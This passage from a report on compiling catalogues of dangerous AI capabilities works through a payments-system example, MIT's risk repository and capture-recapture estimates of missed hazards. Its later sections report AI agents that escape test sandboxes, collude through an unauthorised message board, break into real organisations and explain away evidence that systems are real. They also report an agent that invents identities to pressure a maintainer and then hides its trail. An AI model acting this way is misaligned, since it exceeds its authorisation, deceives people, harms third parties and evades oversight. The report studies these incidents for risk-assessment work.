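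Counting by incident makes this worse. In two of the 27 scams, criminals sent dog owners in Florida fake pictures of their missing dogs to get money for vets' bills. Each of these scams counts as one incident, and so does an investment fraud that used 15,500 web domains. A coder who simply counted incidents would therefore give the two dog scams together twice the weight of the investment fraud.

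A rising count does not necessarily mean AI is becoming more dangerous, either. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incident reports grew by 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, but people were also using AI much more. In the self-harm example, Mengesha and colleagues estimate that harmful responses rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. Over the same period, conversations in which users sought help with suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the share with a harmful response fell from about 60 to 33 per cent.

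A catalogue of severe hazards often benefits most from recording whether an ability has appeared in at least one credible case. Counting further cases can help evaluators decide which safeguards need attention now, but the counts are a poor way to rank abilities by the damage they could do.

### Near misses and early warnings

The most serious objection to mining incident reports is that a record of past harms cannot contain a catastrophe that has not happened yet. A clean record is also weak evidence of safety. If AI caused a week-long payments failure somewhere in the world once every two years on average, there would still be about a 14 per cent chance that a four-year record contained none. This calculation assumes a constant risk, but the risk may be rising as AI systems become more capable.

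Near misses partly answer the objection, because a failed attack can still reveal an ability. The AI Incident Database includes an event from late October 2026 in which AI agents tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated its staff. A company called Trajectory Labs was running the agents in safety tests. The incident involved two abilities on the payments list, so the group could learn about them without waiting for a bank to fail.

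Another advantage of incidents during tests is that the testers can keep a full record of what each agent did, which makes it much easier to separate the AI's contribution from the people's. But testers may have given an agent unusual instructions or removed its safeguards, so a coder needs to know the test conditions before drawing conclusions about ordinary use.

Some of the OECD's hazards are useful for the same reason. On 2 December 2026, the OECD monitor listed a warning from the US National Security Agency and other agencies that advances in AI had revealed weaknesses in current encryption. No harm had followed, but the warning gives the payments group outside evidence for "breaking the encryption that payments rely on", which it had added after a brainstorming session. On the same day, the monitor also listed a British minister's advice to keep two bank accounts, after an AI-assisted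 attack had disrupted welfare and pension services. This entry is closer to the payments example than most of the recorded scams are, although it concerns a government department rather than banks.

Incident data can also correct lists based only on imagination. Anthropic notes that many commentators focus on AI's ability to produce tools for exploiting flaws, whereas its own cases involve AI at nearly every stage of an attack. None of its cyber cases depended on an entirely new technique, but AI did work that had previously required a team. This supports the forward method's emphasis on speed, price and number of copies. However, a catalogue based only on these cases would contain few new kinds of ability.

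The reports do contain practical details that a planning exercise could easily miss. Several groups stole the digital keys that Anthropic's customers use to access its models, then ran their own AI agents at the victims' expense. One activist ran a hacking campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. The payments group therefore can't dismiss "coordinating many agents" by arguing that a few people with little money couldn't afford to run them.

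## Merging the lists

The payments group now has a fault tree, a list of professions, one panellist's suggestion, the notes of a brainstorming session and a few incident reports. Together they contain 18 entries, some of which mean the same thing. To make one catalogue, the group has to match the duplicates, choose a level of detail, separate abilities from outcomes and motives, and record where each entry came from. Each of these decisions changes what a reader of the finished list will see.

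### How MIT sorted 1,725 risks

*The AI Risk Repository* is a much larger exercise of the same kind. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) extracted risks from existing lists and sorted them into 24 categories, called subdomains. The 2026 Delphi panel rated these 24 subdomains. By March 2026, the repository held 1,725 risks from 74 documents.

The researchers adapted their categories from a much-cited taxonomy of risks from language models, published in 2022 by Laura Weidinger and colleagues. They first tried to fit 100 risks into it, but many didn't fit. The taxonomy had no place for AI systems that fail at their task, attacks on AI systems, or competition between developers. The researchers added categories, reworded others, tried another 100 risks, and then coded the 577 that remained in the database at that stage.

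The researchers eventually placed 1,506 of the 1,725 risks, or 87 per cent. The rest were too vague to code or did not meet their definition of a risk.

The median document covered 8 of the 24 categories, so anyone who used a typical document as a complete list would have missed two-thirds of them. The narrowest document covered one category and the broadest covered 20. Some documents are narrow on purpose, such as one that deals only with risks from AI agents interacting with each other. The 24 categories are also incomplete, because the researchers excluded documents about a single sector, such as a list of hazards to payment systems, and those in languages other than English.

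Starting from an existing taxonomy saved time, but Slattery and colleagues accept that it gave them a particular "lens". Repeated versions of the same taxonomy also affect the counts. Three of the 74 documents are versions of Weidinger's taxonomy, and the repository counts each one separately, even though the 2021 and 2022 versions cover the same 13 categories. A subject that appears in all three versions therefore has a count of three even if no other document mentions it, while the welfare of AI systems appears in only two of the 74 documents.

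### Deciding when two entries match

Psychologists use the term "jingle-jangle fallacies" for using one name for different things or different names for one thing. Slattery and colleagues found both in lists of AI risks. "Privacy", for example, can refer to a model leaking personal details from its training data or to a government watching its citizens.

A workable rule for a catalogue of capabilities is that two entries match if the same test would show whether a model has each one. The tree's "finding unknown software flaws" therefore matches the penetration tester's "finding software flaws". "Finding software flaws" and "impersonating staff" both give an attacker a way in, but they don't match, because a model's failure at one is almost no evidence about its ability at the other.

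People will still disagree about particular cases. In the MIT project, a single reviewer assigned each risk to the category that seemed most relevant. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that a second coder would have reduced errors, and they have not yet tested whether outsiders would sort the risks the same way. The payments group can be more careful because its list is short. Its 18 entries form 153 pairs, so at half a minute per pair, two members could each go through them all in about an hour and a quarter and then compare their answers.

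### Abilities, outcomes and motives

Two of MIT's categories are especially hard to tell apart. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI as a tool, for example to write malware or design a biological weapon. "Dangerous capabilities" covers the danger from the abilities themselves, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or accident. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the two overlap in practice, since misuse falls under both.

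The coding suggests that the main difference is who gets the blame. Slattery and colleagues also recorded whether each source attributed a risk to people or to an AI system:

| Category | Attributed to people | Attributed to an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 76% | 14% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 7% | 90% |

They coded the 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues only under these two categories. This is tolerable in a database of risks, because a police officer and an AI developer may want to look up different things. In a catalogue of capabilities, it would produce duplicates such as "hacking by criminals" and "hacking by a misaligned system", even though an evaluator would test for both in much the same way. It is better to list the ability once and name the possible culprits in the route to harm.

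The MIT team made a similar separation. Its category for AI systems that pursue their own goals originally mixed how a system behaves with what it can do, and the researchers split it in two to create "dangerous capabilities". In California, by contrast, amendments to the state's AI bill merged the definition of "dangerous capabilities" into that of "catastrophic risk", according to the State Assembly. That may simplify a statute, but anyone who borrows from it for a catalogue has to separate the abilities from the outcomes again.

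Two of the payments group's candidates need this treatment. One is "online eviction", the idea from the UCL workshop, which is an outcome in which customers lose access to their accounts. One ability that can lead to it is producing false evidence that customers have broken the rules, and the group files this under forging documents.

The panellist's suggestion, "misleading the engineers", describes an aim. An AI system could do it by posing as a colleague, which the list already includes as "impersonating staff", or by falsifying what the engineers see on their screens, which the group adds to the entry "disabling recovery systems". "Misleading the engineers" stays in the tree as a step but doesn't need its own entry. The panellist might reasonably object that this makes the idea harder to find.

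### The 2023 list, copied twice

The repository has both a short definition of "dangerous capabilities" and a longer description. Their wording is close to the nine entries of 2023.

| Entry in 2023 | Repository's short definition | Repository's longer description |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Same | Same |
| Deception | Same | Same |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Same | Manipulation and persuasion |
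| Political strategy | Same | Political strategy and knowledge of social dynamics |
| Weapons acquisition | Weapons development and acquisition | Research and development of novel weapons |
| Long-horizon planning | Missing | Strategic planning |
| AI development | Same | Building new dangerous models or altering existing ones |
| Situational awareness | Same | Same |
| Self-proliferation | Same | Same |

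The short definition leaves seven of the nine names unchanged, and the last three are in the same order. Slattery and colleagues reuse the names openly, citing the 2023 paper throughout the longer description.

The Delphi study then used the short definition word for word. MIT credits the repository for all 24 definitions on the study's website, and the study's five core researchers are all among the repository's ten authors. The experts who rated "dangerous capabilities" in 2025 therefore saw the 2023 list minus long-horizon planning.

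Scholars who compare old manuscripts pay particular attention to shared mistakes, because two scribes working independently can easily both be right but are less likely to make the same mistake. Similarly, even without the citations, a reader could guess from the missing entry that the panel's definition came from the repository rather than directly from the 2023 table.

Copying matters when people treat agreement between lists as a sign that nothing is missing. Suppose, with invented figures, that anyone making a list alone has a 50 per cent chance of missing a certain hazard:

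- five people working independently all miss it: 0.5⁵ ≈ 3 per cent
- one person makes a list and four copy it unchanged: 50 per cent
- one person makes a list, and each of four copyists has a 10 per cent chance of noticing the gap: 0.5 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 33 per cent

In the last case, five lists provide only slightly more reassurance than one.

Agreement between lists is better evidence that the shared entries belong than that nothing is missing. Slattery and colleagues had 73 other documents for comparison and could have dropped political strategy if it had looked foolish. People notice a bad entry on a list more easily than a missing one, as the experiments with the car that would not start showed.

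### Why company lists look alike

The companies' safety frameworks also agree to a striking extent. METR compared twelve of them in December 2025, and its summary of the threats each one covers gives these totals:

| Domain | Frameworks that cover it |
|---|---|
| Chemical or biological weapons | 11 |
| Cyberattacks | 10, or 11 with Cohere's entry on malware |
| Automated AI research, autonomy or loss of control | 8, of which 6 name AI research |
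| Persuasion or manipulation | 2 (Google DeepMind and NVIDIA) |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same concentration on weapons, cyber and autonomy. It adds that a minority of frameworks cover other subjects, such as large-scale unlawful discrimination and child sexual exploitation.

METR's totals are already somewhat dated because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published updated frameworks by July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Meta added loss of control, which alone would raise the third total to nine, and OpenAI's separate compliance framework would raise the fourth to three.

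One explanation for the agreement is shared evidence. If biological weapons and cyberattacks are among the worst dangers, competent people who study the question separately should all identify them. METR mentions separate assessments of biological risk by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the research organisation RAND. Meta reached the same two domains by working backward from outcomes. The companies also did not simply adopt the 2023 table. In METR's summary, none of the twelve frameworks lists political strategy or long-horizon planning among its main threats, so someone must have decided to leave them out.

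The other explanation is shared authorship. Thirteen of the 2023 paper's 21 authors worked at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, the first three companies to publish detailed frameworks. When METR compared those three frameworks in August 2024, they all already covered biological weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy. The other companies could read them before writing their own. METR had proposed the idea of such frameworks in 2023. It began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, which employed Paul Christiano, another of the 21 authors.

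Outsiders can't easily separate the two explanations because the companies publish little about their searches. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) notes that Google DeepMind attributed its choice of domains to "early research" without describing a formal process.

The law isn't an independent check either. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* examined American state bills up to June 2026 and found that the most demanding failed, while more modest bills that mirrored industry practice became law.

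Weapons and cyberattacks probably stay on nearly every list mainly because of shared evidence. Companies have now tested for both, and OpenAI has had to respond to a model with critical cyber capabilities. Shared authorship seems to better explain why the lists so rarely contain anything else, although companies that apply similar filters would also end up with similar orphan risks. A useful experiment would be to ask people who have never read a frontier safety framework, such as hospital managers or grid engineers, to draw up a list. If they chose the same domains, the agreement would mean much more.

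### Fourteen payments entries

The payments group's tree has six entries and its list of professions has seven. Three entries appear in both, which leaves ten distinct entries. Brainstorming adds three more and the incident reports add one.

| Source | Abilities | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Tree and professions | Finding software flaws; impersonating staff; spreading rumours | 3 |
| Tree only | Staying unnoticed in a network; planning over many steps; coordinating many agents | 6 |
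| Professions only | Knowing settlement systems; trading at scale; forging documents; slipping faults into code | 10 |
| Brainstorming | Breaking the encryption that payments rely on; persuading an insider; disabling recovery systems | 13 |
| Incident reports | Getting past limits set by an operator | 14 |

The three matches are weaker confirmation than they look, because the same people made both lists and had already drawn the tree when they started on the professions. They may have recognised "impersonating staff" in the help-desk worker's job partly because they were already thinking about it.

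The total also depends on wording. "Planning over many steps" is so broad that it matches nothing on the list of professions. If the group rewrote it as "planning how to disrupt settlement", they could reasonably match it with knowledge of settlement systems, because a test of the first would also test the second. The lists would then have four entries in common and the total would fall to 13.

Alternatively, the group could split planning into three abilities: choosing targets whose failure would spread, timing the steps across several banks, and changing the plan when engineers respond. The tree would then have eight entries, and the total would rise to 16.

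| Wording of the planning entry | Tree | Professions | In common | Total after all methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning over many steps | 6 | 7 | 3 | 14 |
| Planning how to disrupt settlement | 6 | 7 | 4 | 13 |
| Three narrower abilities | 8 | 7 | 3 | 16 |

The danger is the same in each of these rows. A catalogue with 16 entries is therefore not necessarily more complete than one with 13, and two groups can compare their totals only if they worked at a similar level of detail.

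The three narrower abilities are the most useful to evaluators, because a model that can plan a wedding might still be unable to time an attack on several banks. But if the group splits every entry this finely, readers will struggle to take in the list. A good compromise is to use two levels, like MIT's seven domains and 24 subdomains. The group keeps "planning over many steps" as a main entry and puts the three narrower abilities under it. It does the same with "spreading rumours", which covers producing rumours and getting people to believe them. It counts only the main entries, so the total stays at 14.

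### A record for each entry

Every merger loses information, and some mergers will turn out to be wrong. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the MIT database links each risk to its source, with the title, authors, supporting quotations and page numbers. A reader who doubts a classification can therefore check the original wording.

The payments group needs something similar but shorter. Five fields are enough, as in this invented record:

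| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Ability | Disabling recovery systems, including falsifying what engineers see while they repair a fault |
| Route to harm | An attacker sabotages a shared payment system, and the banks cannot restore it for a week |
| Source method | Brainstorming, from the guide word "duration"; merged with part of a panellist's suggestion, "misleading the engineers" |
| Evidence | A scenario only; no matching incident or test so far |
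| Who disagreed | The panellist wanted a separate entry; 17 of 20 panellists had rated the original suggestion as unimportant |

The source field should also name any earlier list that the proposer had read. Otherwise, a reader who finds the same ability in the 2023 table and in the group's catalogue may count one idea as two independent discoveries. The evidence field should record whether the ability was imagined, shown in a test or seen in an incident, because people tend to forget the difference once an entry has been listed for a few years.

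The last field is still useful after the group has made its decision. The three panellists who rated the suggestion highly were the ones with experience of repairing a payment system. If a real outage later lasts longer than expected, the group will know which decision to reopen and whom to ask first.

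## Estimating what the list still misses

The payments group's list has 14 entries, and the group has no obvious way to tell whether a complete list would have 15 or 50. It can use the overlap between two separate searches to estimate how many hazards nobody has thought of. It can also check how well older catalogues made by similar methods predicted what happened later.

### Two workshops at one clinic

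If two searches of the same system find mostly the same hazards, there are probably few left to find. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) compared two such searches in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*. They studied a London service where pharmacists manage patients on warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. Patients come in every six to eight weeks for a blood test, which the pharmacist uses to set the next dose.

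Two groups of five people analysed the service on the same day and had no contact with each other. Each group had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, none of whom had used such methods before. Both groups had the same facilitators and worked from the same diagram of the clinic's tasks. One group spent two hours on SWIFT, the structured what-if technique. The other spent six hours, including lunch, on a healthcare version of failure mode and effects analysis, in which people list the ways each step of a process could fail and rate each failure for likelihood and severity.

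| | What-if group | Failure mode group |
|---|---|---|
| Risks found | 61 | 72 |
| Matched on the other list | 17 | 16 |
| Partly matched | 11 | 14 |
| Not matched | 33 | 42 |

The numbers of matches differ because one broad risk sometimes covered two narrower ones on the other list. Even with partial matches included, fewer than half of either group's risks appeared on the other list. Agreement was no better on the most serious risks. The failure mode group picked out 12 top-rated risks for further analysis. The what-if group had identified none of them fully and five partly.

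The groups agreed most about the blood test, where four of the five risks on each list matched. For scheduling appointments, one group listed five risks and the other 13, and none fully matched. This may be because a routine test can go wrong in a few well-known ways, while there are many ways to lose track of a patient.

Both groups also missed problems that the clinic already knew about. Earlier incident investigations had identified communication with family doctors and other services as a key problem, but it was largely absent from both lists. Neither group mentioned hygiene or the safe handling of needles, although the clinic takes blood. The failure mode group discussed whether patients understood their treatment, but set the subject aside because it didn't fit the structure of the exercise, and never added it to the final list.

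Potts and colleagues see the scope of the analysis as a central problem. The diagram covered only tasks the clinic controlled, but the most serious risks seemed to arise when patients moved between services. They advise analysts to write down whatever seems out of scope and review it regularly, in case the scope needs to change. The payments group could keep a similar record of ideas like online eviction.

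The two methods took different amounts of time, and nine of the ten participants wanted more time, so longer sessions might have produced lists that overlapped more. But people who use the same method disagree too. Potts and colleagues describe an earlier study by Nada Shebl and colleagues in which two groups applied failure mode analysis to the same process of care. The groups mapped the process similarly, but few risks appeared on both lists, and the groups rated the severity of those risks differently.

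Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, also compared two hospital teams' analyses of the use of two antibiotics with other evidence, including the hospital's incident reports. Potts and colleagues cite it as another case in which hazard analyses agreed poorly with other sources.

### From overlap to an estimate

Ecologists face a similar problem when they want to know how many fish live in a pond. They can catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later make a second catch. This is capture-recapture. If *M* is the number of marked fish, *C* the size of the second catch, *R* the number of marked fish in it, and *N* the unknown total, then the share of marked fish should be about the same in the second catch as in the pond:

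R / C ≈ M / N, so N ≈ M × C / R

With 50 marked fish and a second catch of 40 that includes 10 of them, the estimate is 200.

The simple formula breaks down if the second catch contains no marked fish, and it tends to give answers that are too high when the catches are small. Douglas Chapman's 1951 version corrects for this:

N = (M + 1)(C + 1) / (R + 1) − 1

For example, suppose a pond has three fish, and someone marks two of them and then catches two at random. Of the three equally likely catches, one contains both marked fish and the other two contain one each. The simple formula gives estimates of 2, 4 and 4, which average 3.33. Chapman's gives 2, 3.5 and 3.5, which average exactly 3, the true number.

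For hazards, the first list does the marking and the second is the new catch. Potts and colleagues counted each partial match as half a match. That makes the overlap 22.5 from the what-if group's side and 23 from the other, and the midpoint reproduces their published estimate:

N = 62 × 73 / 23.75 − 1 ≈ 190

The two groups had found about 110 different risks between them, so about 80 would still be missing.

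That figure is very rough. Counting partial matches as full matches would lower the estimate to about 150, and ignoring them would raise it to about 258. The two researchers who matched the lists agreed only moderately at first, with a score of 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement. The formula also gives very different results for single tasks, with about 6 risks in the blood test, nearly all of which the groups had found, and about 55 in scheduling appointments.

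### Thirteen predicted, fourteen found

The payments group can apply the formula to its tree, which has six entries, and its list of professions, which has seven. Three entries appear in both:

N = 7 × 8 / 4 − 1 = 13

The two lists contain ten different abilities, so by the formula's estimate three are missing. Brainstorming and incident reports then added four, for a total of 14, and there may well be more.

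A miss of one proves little, because the standard error is about 2.9 with lists this short. Even under ideal conditions, the true total could easily be anywhere from 10 to 19. The wording of entries matters about as much. The estimate would fall to about 10 if the group rewrote "planning over many steps" to match knowledge of settlement systems, and rise to 17 if it split planning into three abilities.

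But the estimate is probably too low, because the same people made both lists. They are likely to notice the same capabilities each time and miss the same others, which makes the lists overlap more. A larger overlap lowers the estimate of how many capabilities are missing, even if both lists omit many.

The same thing can happen when the searches are independent but some hazards are much easier to find than others. Suppose there are 20 hazards. Ten are obvious, and each method has an 80 per cent chance of finding any one of them. The other ten are obscure, and the chance is 10 per cent. On average, each method finds nine hazards and the overlap is 6.5:

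N = 10 × 10 / 7.5 − 1 ≈ 12.3

The two lists together contain 11.5 different hazards on average, so it looks as if about one is missing. In fact, 8.5 are.

At the clinic, the problem of communication with family doctors was very unlikely to appear on either list, because the shared diagram left it out. The estimate of 190 therefore covers only the kinds of risk that people could find by working from that diagram.

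Other conditions can push the estimate in either direction.

| Condition | How a catalogue might break it | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The searches are independent | The same people make both lists, or one group reads the other's | Too low |
| | Each group deliberately looks where the other did not | Too high |
| Every hazard is equally easy to find | Some are famous and others obscure | Too low |
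| People recognise matches correctly | They overlook matches between differently worded entries | Too high |
| | They match entries that are really different | Too low |
| Every entry is a real hazard | Harmless entries pad out one of the lists | Too high |
| The total stays the same | A new AI model brings new abilities between the searches | The estimate no longer describes a single date |

The backward and forward methods cover different areas, which may have offset some of the effect of using the same people for both, but the group can't tell how much. It would learn more by asking people who have never seen the tree to make a new list and comparing the two lists. If the overlap were small, the group should keep searching. A large overlap would be less informative, since the newcomers might share the group's blind spots.

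### The break-ins of 2026

Comparing old catalogues with later events avoids some of these problems, because the events don't depend on what a workshop thought of. The events of 2026 are a demanding test. That year, AI agents broke into the systems of several organisations that nobody had told them to attack.

The best-known victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. It reported an attack by an AI agent on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were responsible. The models had escaped from a hacking test that OpenAI was running with some of their safeguards off.

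OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the events back to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note asking other agents for a missing file. It left the note in a service meant only for installing software. Agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were soon using the service as a message board, and some reached the internet through it. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Their staff rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the board, but by 8 July the agents had made another.

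Many of the agents were stuck. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents searched for the answers elsewhere and divided the work, with some looking for flaws and others for passwords. They got into Hugging Face by combining exposed login details with previously unknown flaws, and ran code on dozens of its servers. Most already had the secret text the test asked for, but carried on because they had read that the test also checked how they had found it. OpenAI's version did not check this.

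Some agents declined to take part, calling the activity unethical. Another stopped because it was about to run unauthorised code on a real company's system, then continued when a second agent posted an approval and a six-minute deadline. OpenAI later found that its system for monitoring models' written reasoning, which had not been running on these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

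The disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents found in 141,006 test runs. The Claude models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In one incident, the fictional target had the same name as a real company, and the model took several hundred rows of data from that company. In another, a model called Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

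In July, Anthropic described these incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures. It changed its mind after a longer investigation, which also found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic now thinks that the models reasoned in a biased way, explaining away evidence that the internet was real, and that they pursued their tasks recklessly. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

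The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), by contrast, had deliberately given its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge in July 2026. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, and Mythos 5 took 17 of these. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the agent, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

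Another case began with ordinary research, a more common setting than a hacking test. *‘Extreme concern’ over first known AI hack of a government system*, by Whiteman, Gold and Saltman for CNN, reported that in June an OpenAI agent looking up health spending got into non-public files on an Australian government statistics portal. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The company later alerted dozens of institutions around the world that its agents might have behaved improperly on their websites, according to Business Standard's *When AI agents go rogue*.

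### Scoring three older lists

The test uses entries from three catalogues: four examples from the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, the six crimes that UCL's workshop ranked as high concerns in its 2020 results, and the nine entries of the 2023 table. The scores run to early December 2026 and follow three rules:

- **Confirmed:** a credible account describes AI doing what the entry describes, to real people or systems.
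- **Partly:** the account covers only part of the entry, or leaves the effect in doubt.
- **Not yet:** there seems to be no well-documented public case.

Laboratory results don't count on their own. A failed attempt can count unless the entry requires success, as the one for persuasion does.

| Entry from 2018 or 2020 | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Automated hacking (2018) | Confirmed | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without human direction |
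| Impersonation with synthetic speech (2018) | Confirmed | Voice-cloning scams |
| Targeted propaganda (2018) | Partly | A French agency mass-produced slanted news with AI, but most of it drew little visible response |
| Swarm of thousands of micro-drones (2018) | Not yet | |
| Fake audio and video for impersonation (2020) | Confirmed | Scammers reportedly posed as Veriff's chief executive on live video |
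| Driverless vehicles as weapons (2020) | Not yet | |
| Tailored phishing (2020) | Confirmed | The agent in AISI's test sent deceptive messages to real people it had researched |
| Disruption of AI-controlled systems (2020) | Partly | The same agent planted instructions meant to hijack other AI tools, with no known disruption |
| Large-scale blackmail (2020) | Partly | Anthropic reported in 2025 that a criminal had used Claude to extort at least 17 organisations |
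| AI-written fake news (2020) | Confirmed | The French agency's articles |

The 2023 entries are mostly abilities, so a single convincing demonstration on a real system can confirm one.

| Entry from 2023 | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Confirmed | OpenAI's agents found and used unknown flaws |
| Deception | Confirmed | Invented identities in AISI's test |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Partly | Chatbots have reinforced users' harmful beliefs, but the software maintainer wasn't persuaded |
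| Political strategy | Not yet | |
| Weapons acquisition | Partly | AI models were a source of advice on toxic compounds in connection with an attack in India |
| Long-horizon planning | Confirmed | Anthropic's models worked for 10 to 34 hours per run and changed their plans when they met obstacles |
| AI development | Partly | Developers use AI for major parts of their safety work, but no known case involves AI building a dangerous system by itself |
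| Situational awareness | Partly | Models often consider whether they are in a test, but two Claude models mistook the real internet for a simulation |
| Self-proliferation | Partly | OpenAI's agents escaped their environment, but Mythos 5 failed to get money for a phone number, and no Claude model tried to copy itself out |

The evidence on weapons comes from Stephen Casper's interview with the Harvard Gazette. He also said in it that there had been no major biological or chemical incident involving AI so far. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models have surpassed PhD-level experts on some tests of abilities relevant to biological and chemical misuse. A test score doesn't count as an event under these rules, but it is a good reason not to find "partly" reassuring.

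Of the 19 entries, eight are confirmed, eight are partly confirmed and three are not yet confirmed. This is a respectable result, especially for the 2023 table, whose entries had only three years to be confirmed. The two physical threats were the least confirmed. Both are vivid and need specialised machines, whereas faking a voice needs only a computer.

The scoring counts predictions that came true late. The 2018 report covered technology plausible within five years, but the clearest case of automated hacking came after eight. The scoring also favours broad entries. Nearly any break-in by an AI system would confirm "cyber-offence", while the drone entry requires a swarm of very small drones.

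### What none of the entries named

The most important thing the list misses is how OpenAI's agents found one another. Agents working on separate tasks shared discoveries and computing power through an unauthorised channel, and could do more together than alone. AISI saw a smaller version, in which one agent left public messages offering to collaborate and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

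Shevlane and colleagues came close to listing collusion as a capability. They advised developers to test whether a model could be induced to collude with other AI systems against human interests, but they treated this as a matter of alignment and left it out of their table of capabilities. Under self-proliferation, the table does mention a model that operates many other AI systems. But there one system controls the rest, whereas OpenAI's agents started with a note and an answer. OpenAI believes this behavior grew out of training agents to work in teams.

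Another gap is a model's mistaken beliefs about its surroundings. The 2023 table lists understanding its situation too well as a danger, but in two of Anthropic's incidents, the models wrongly decided that they were in a simulation and attacked real systems. Shevlane and colleagues deliberately excluded harm from incompetence, so the gap is consistent with their own rule. That rule looks weaker now, because a model with such poor judgement can do serious damage if it is also a very good hacker.

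Two further harms, AI "nudification" and sycophancy, affect individuals. Nudification is missing from the 2023 table and from the other entries scored here. Sycophancy, which Bengio and colleagues want researchers to study, means that models tend to agree with users even when this reinforces harmful beliefs. It is almost the reverse of the 2023 entry on persuasion, because the model doesn't change the user's mind.

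The payments group picks up a minor detail from OpenAI's timeline. On 4 July, the agents used the software service so heavily that it stopped working. If banks' AI agents found a way to exchange messages through a shared payment system, their traffic could bring it down without any attacker. The list already includes "Coordinating many agents", but only as something an attacker would do on purpose. The group broadens the entry to include agents that start coordinating by themselves, so the total stays at 14.

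### Hindsight and missing cases

Anyone who scores an old list knows how things turned out, and will tend to read vague entries as predictions of what happened. The scores above may have this bias, because the rules and the examples came after the events. In a fairer test, one person would write down what would count as confirmation for each entry, without seeing the incident reports, and another would do the scoring.

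The organiser could also mix the real entries with plausible decoys that no catalogue ever contained, such as "forging scientific data" or "manipulating auctions", and ask the scorer to judge them all. If the decoys scored as well as the real entries, the list's good score would be due more to generous scoring than to foresight.

The record also changes. Someone scoring situational awareness in August 2026 would have had only Anthropic's first explanation, that the models attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. By the next month, Anthropic regretted making such strong claims about what the models believed.

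Many events never enter the record, or enter it late. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the break-ins. OpenAI learned of the June incident in Australia only in August. Its agents had also left thousands of posts on a disused German wiki, which the company acknowledged only after outside researchers published a report, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). In *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*, by Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, former US defence official Gregory Allen said that Anthropic had found its cases because it started looking, and that nobody knew how widespread such hacking was.

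A hospital study provides a rare measurement of how much the number of problems found depends on how people look for them. *Prospective methods for identifying perioperative risk‐assessment methods for patient safety* (Heideveld‐Chevalking, Calsbeek and colleagues, 2019) describes the study, which compared three ways of recording departures from normal practice in 211 operations. Per 100 operations, trained observers in the room recorded 65 departures, staff who filled in cards by hand reported seven, and the electronic reporting system received one.

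"Not yet" is therefore the least reliable of the three scores. Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million transcripts for signs that its models had reached the internet, so break-ins by its agents are now fairly well documented. There is no public sign of a comparable search for models being used in political strategy, and a campaign that used an AI model to plan its strategy would have little reason to disclose that.
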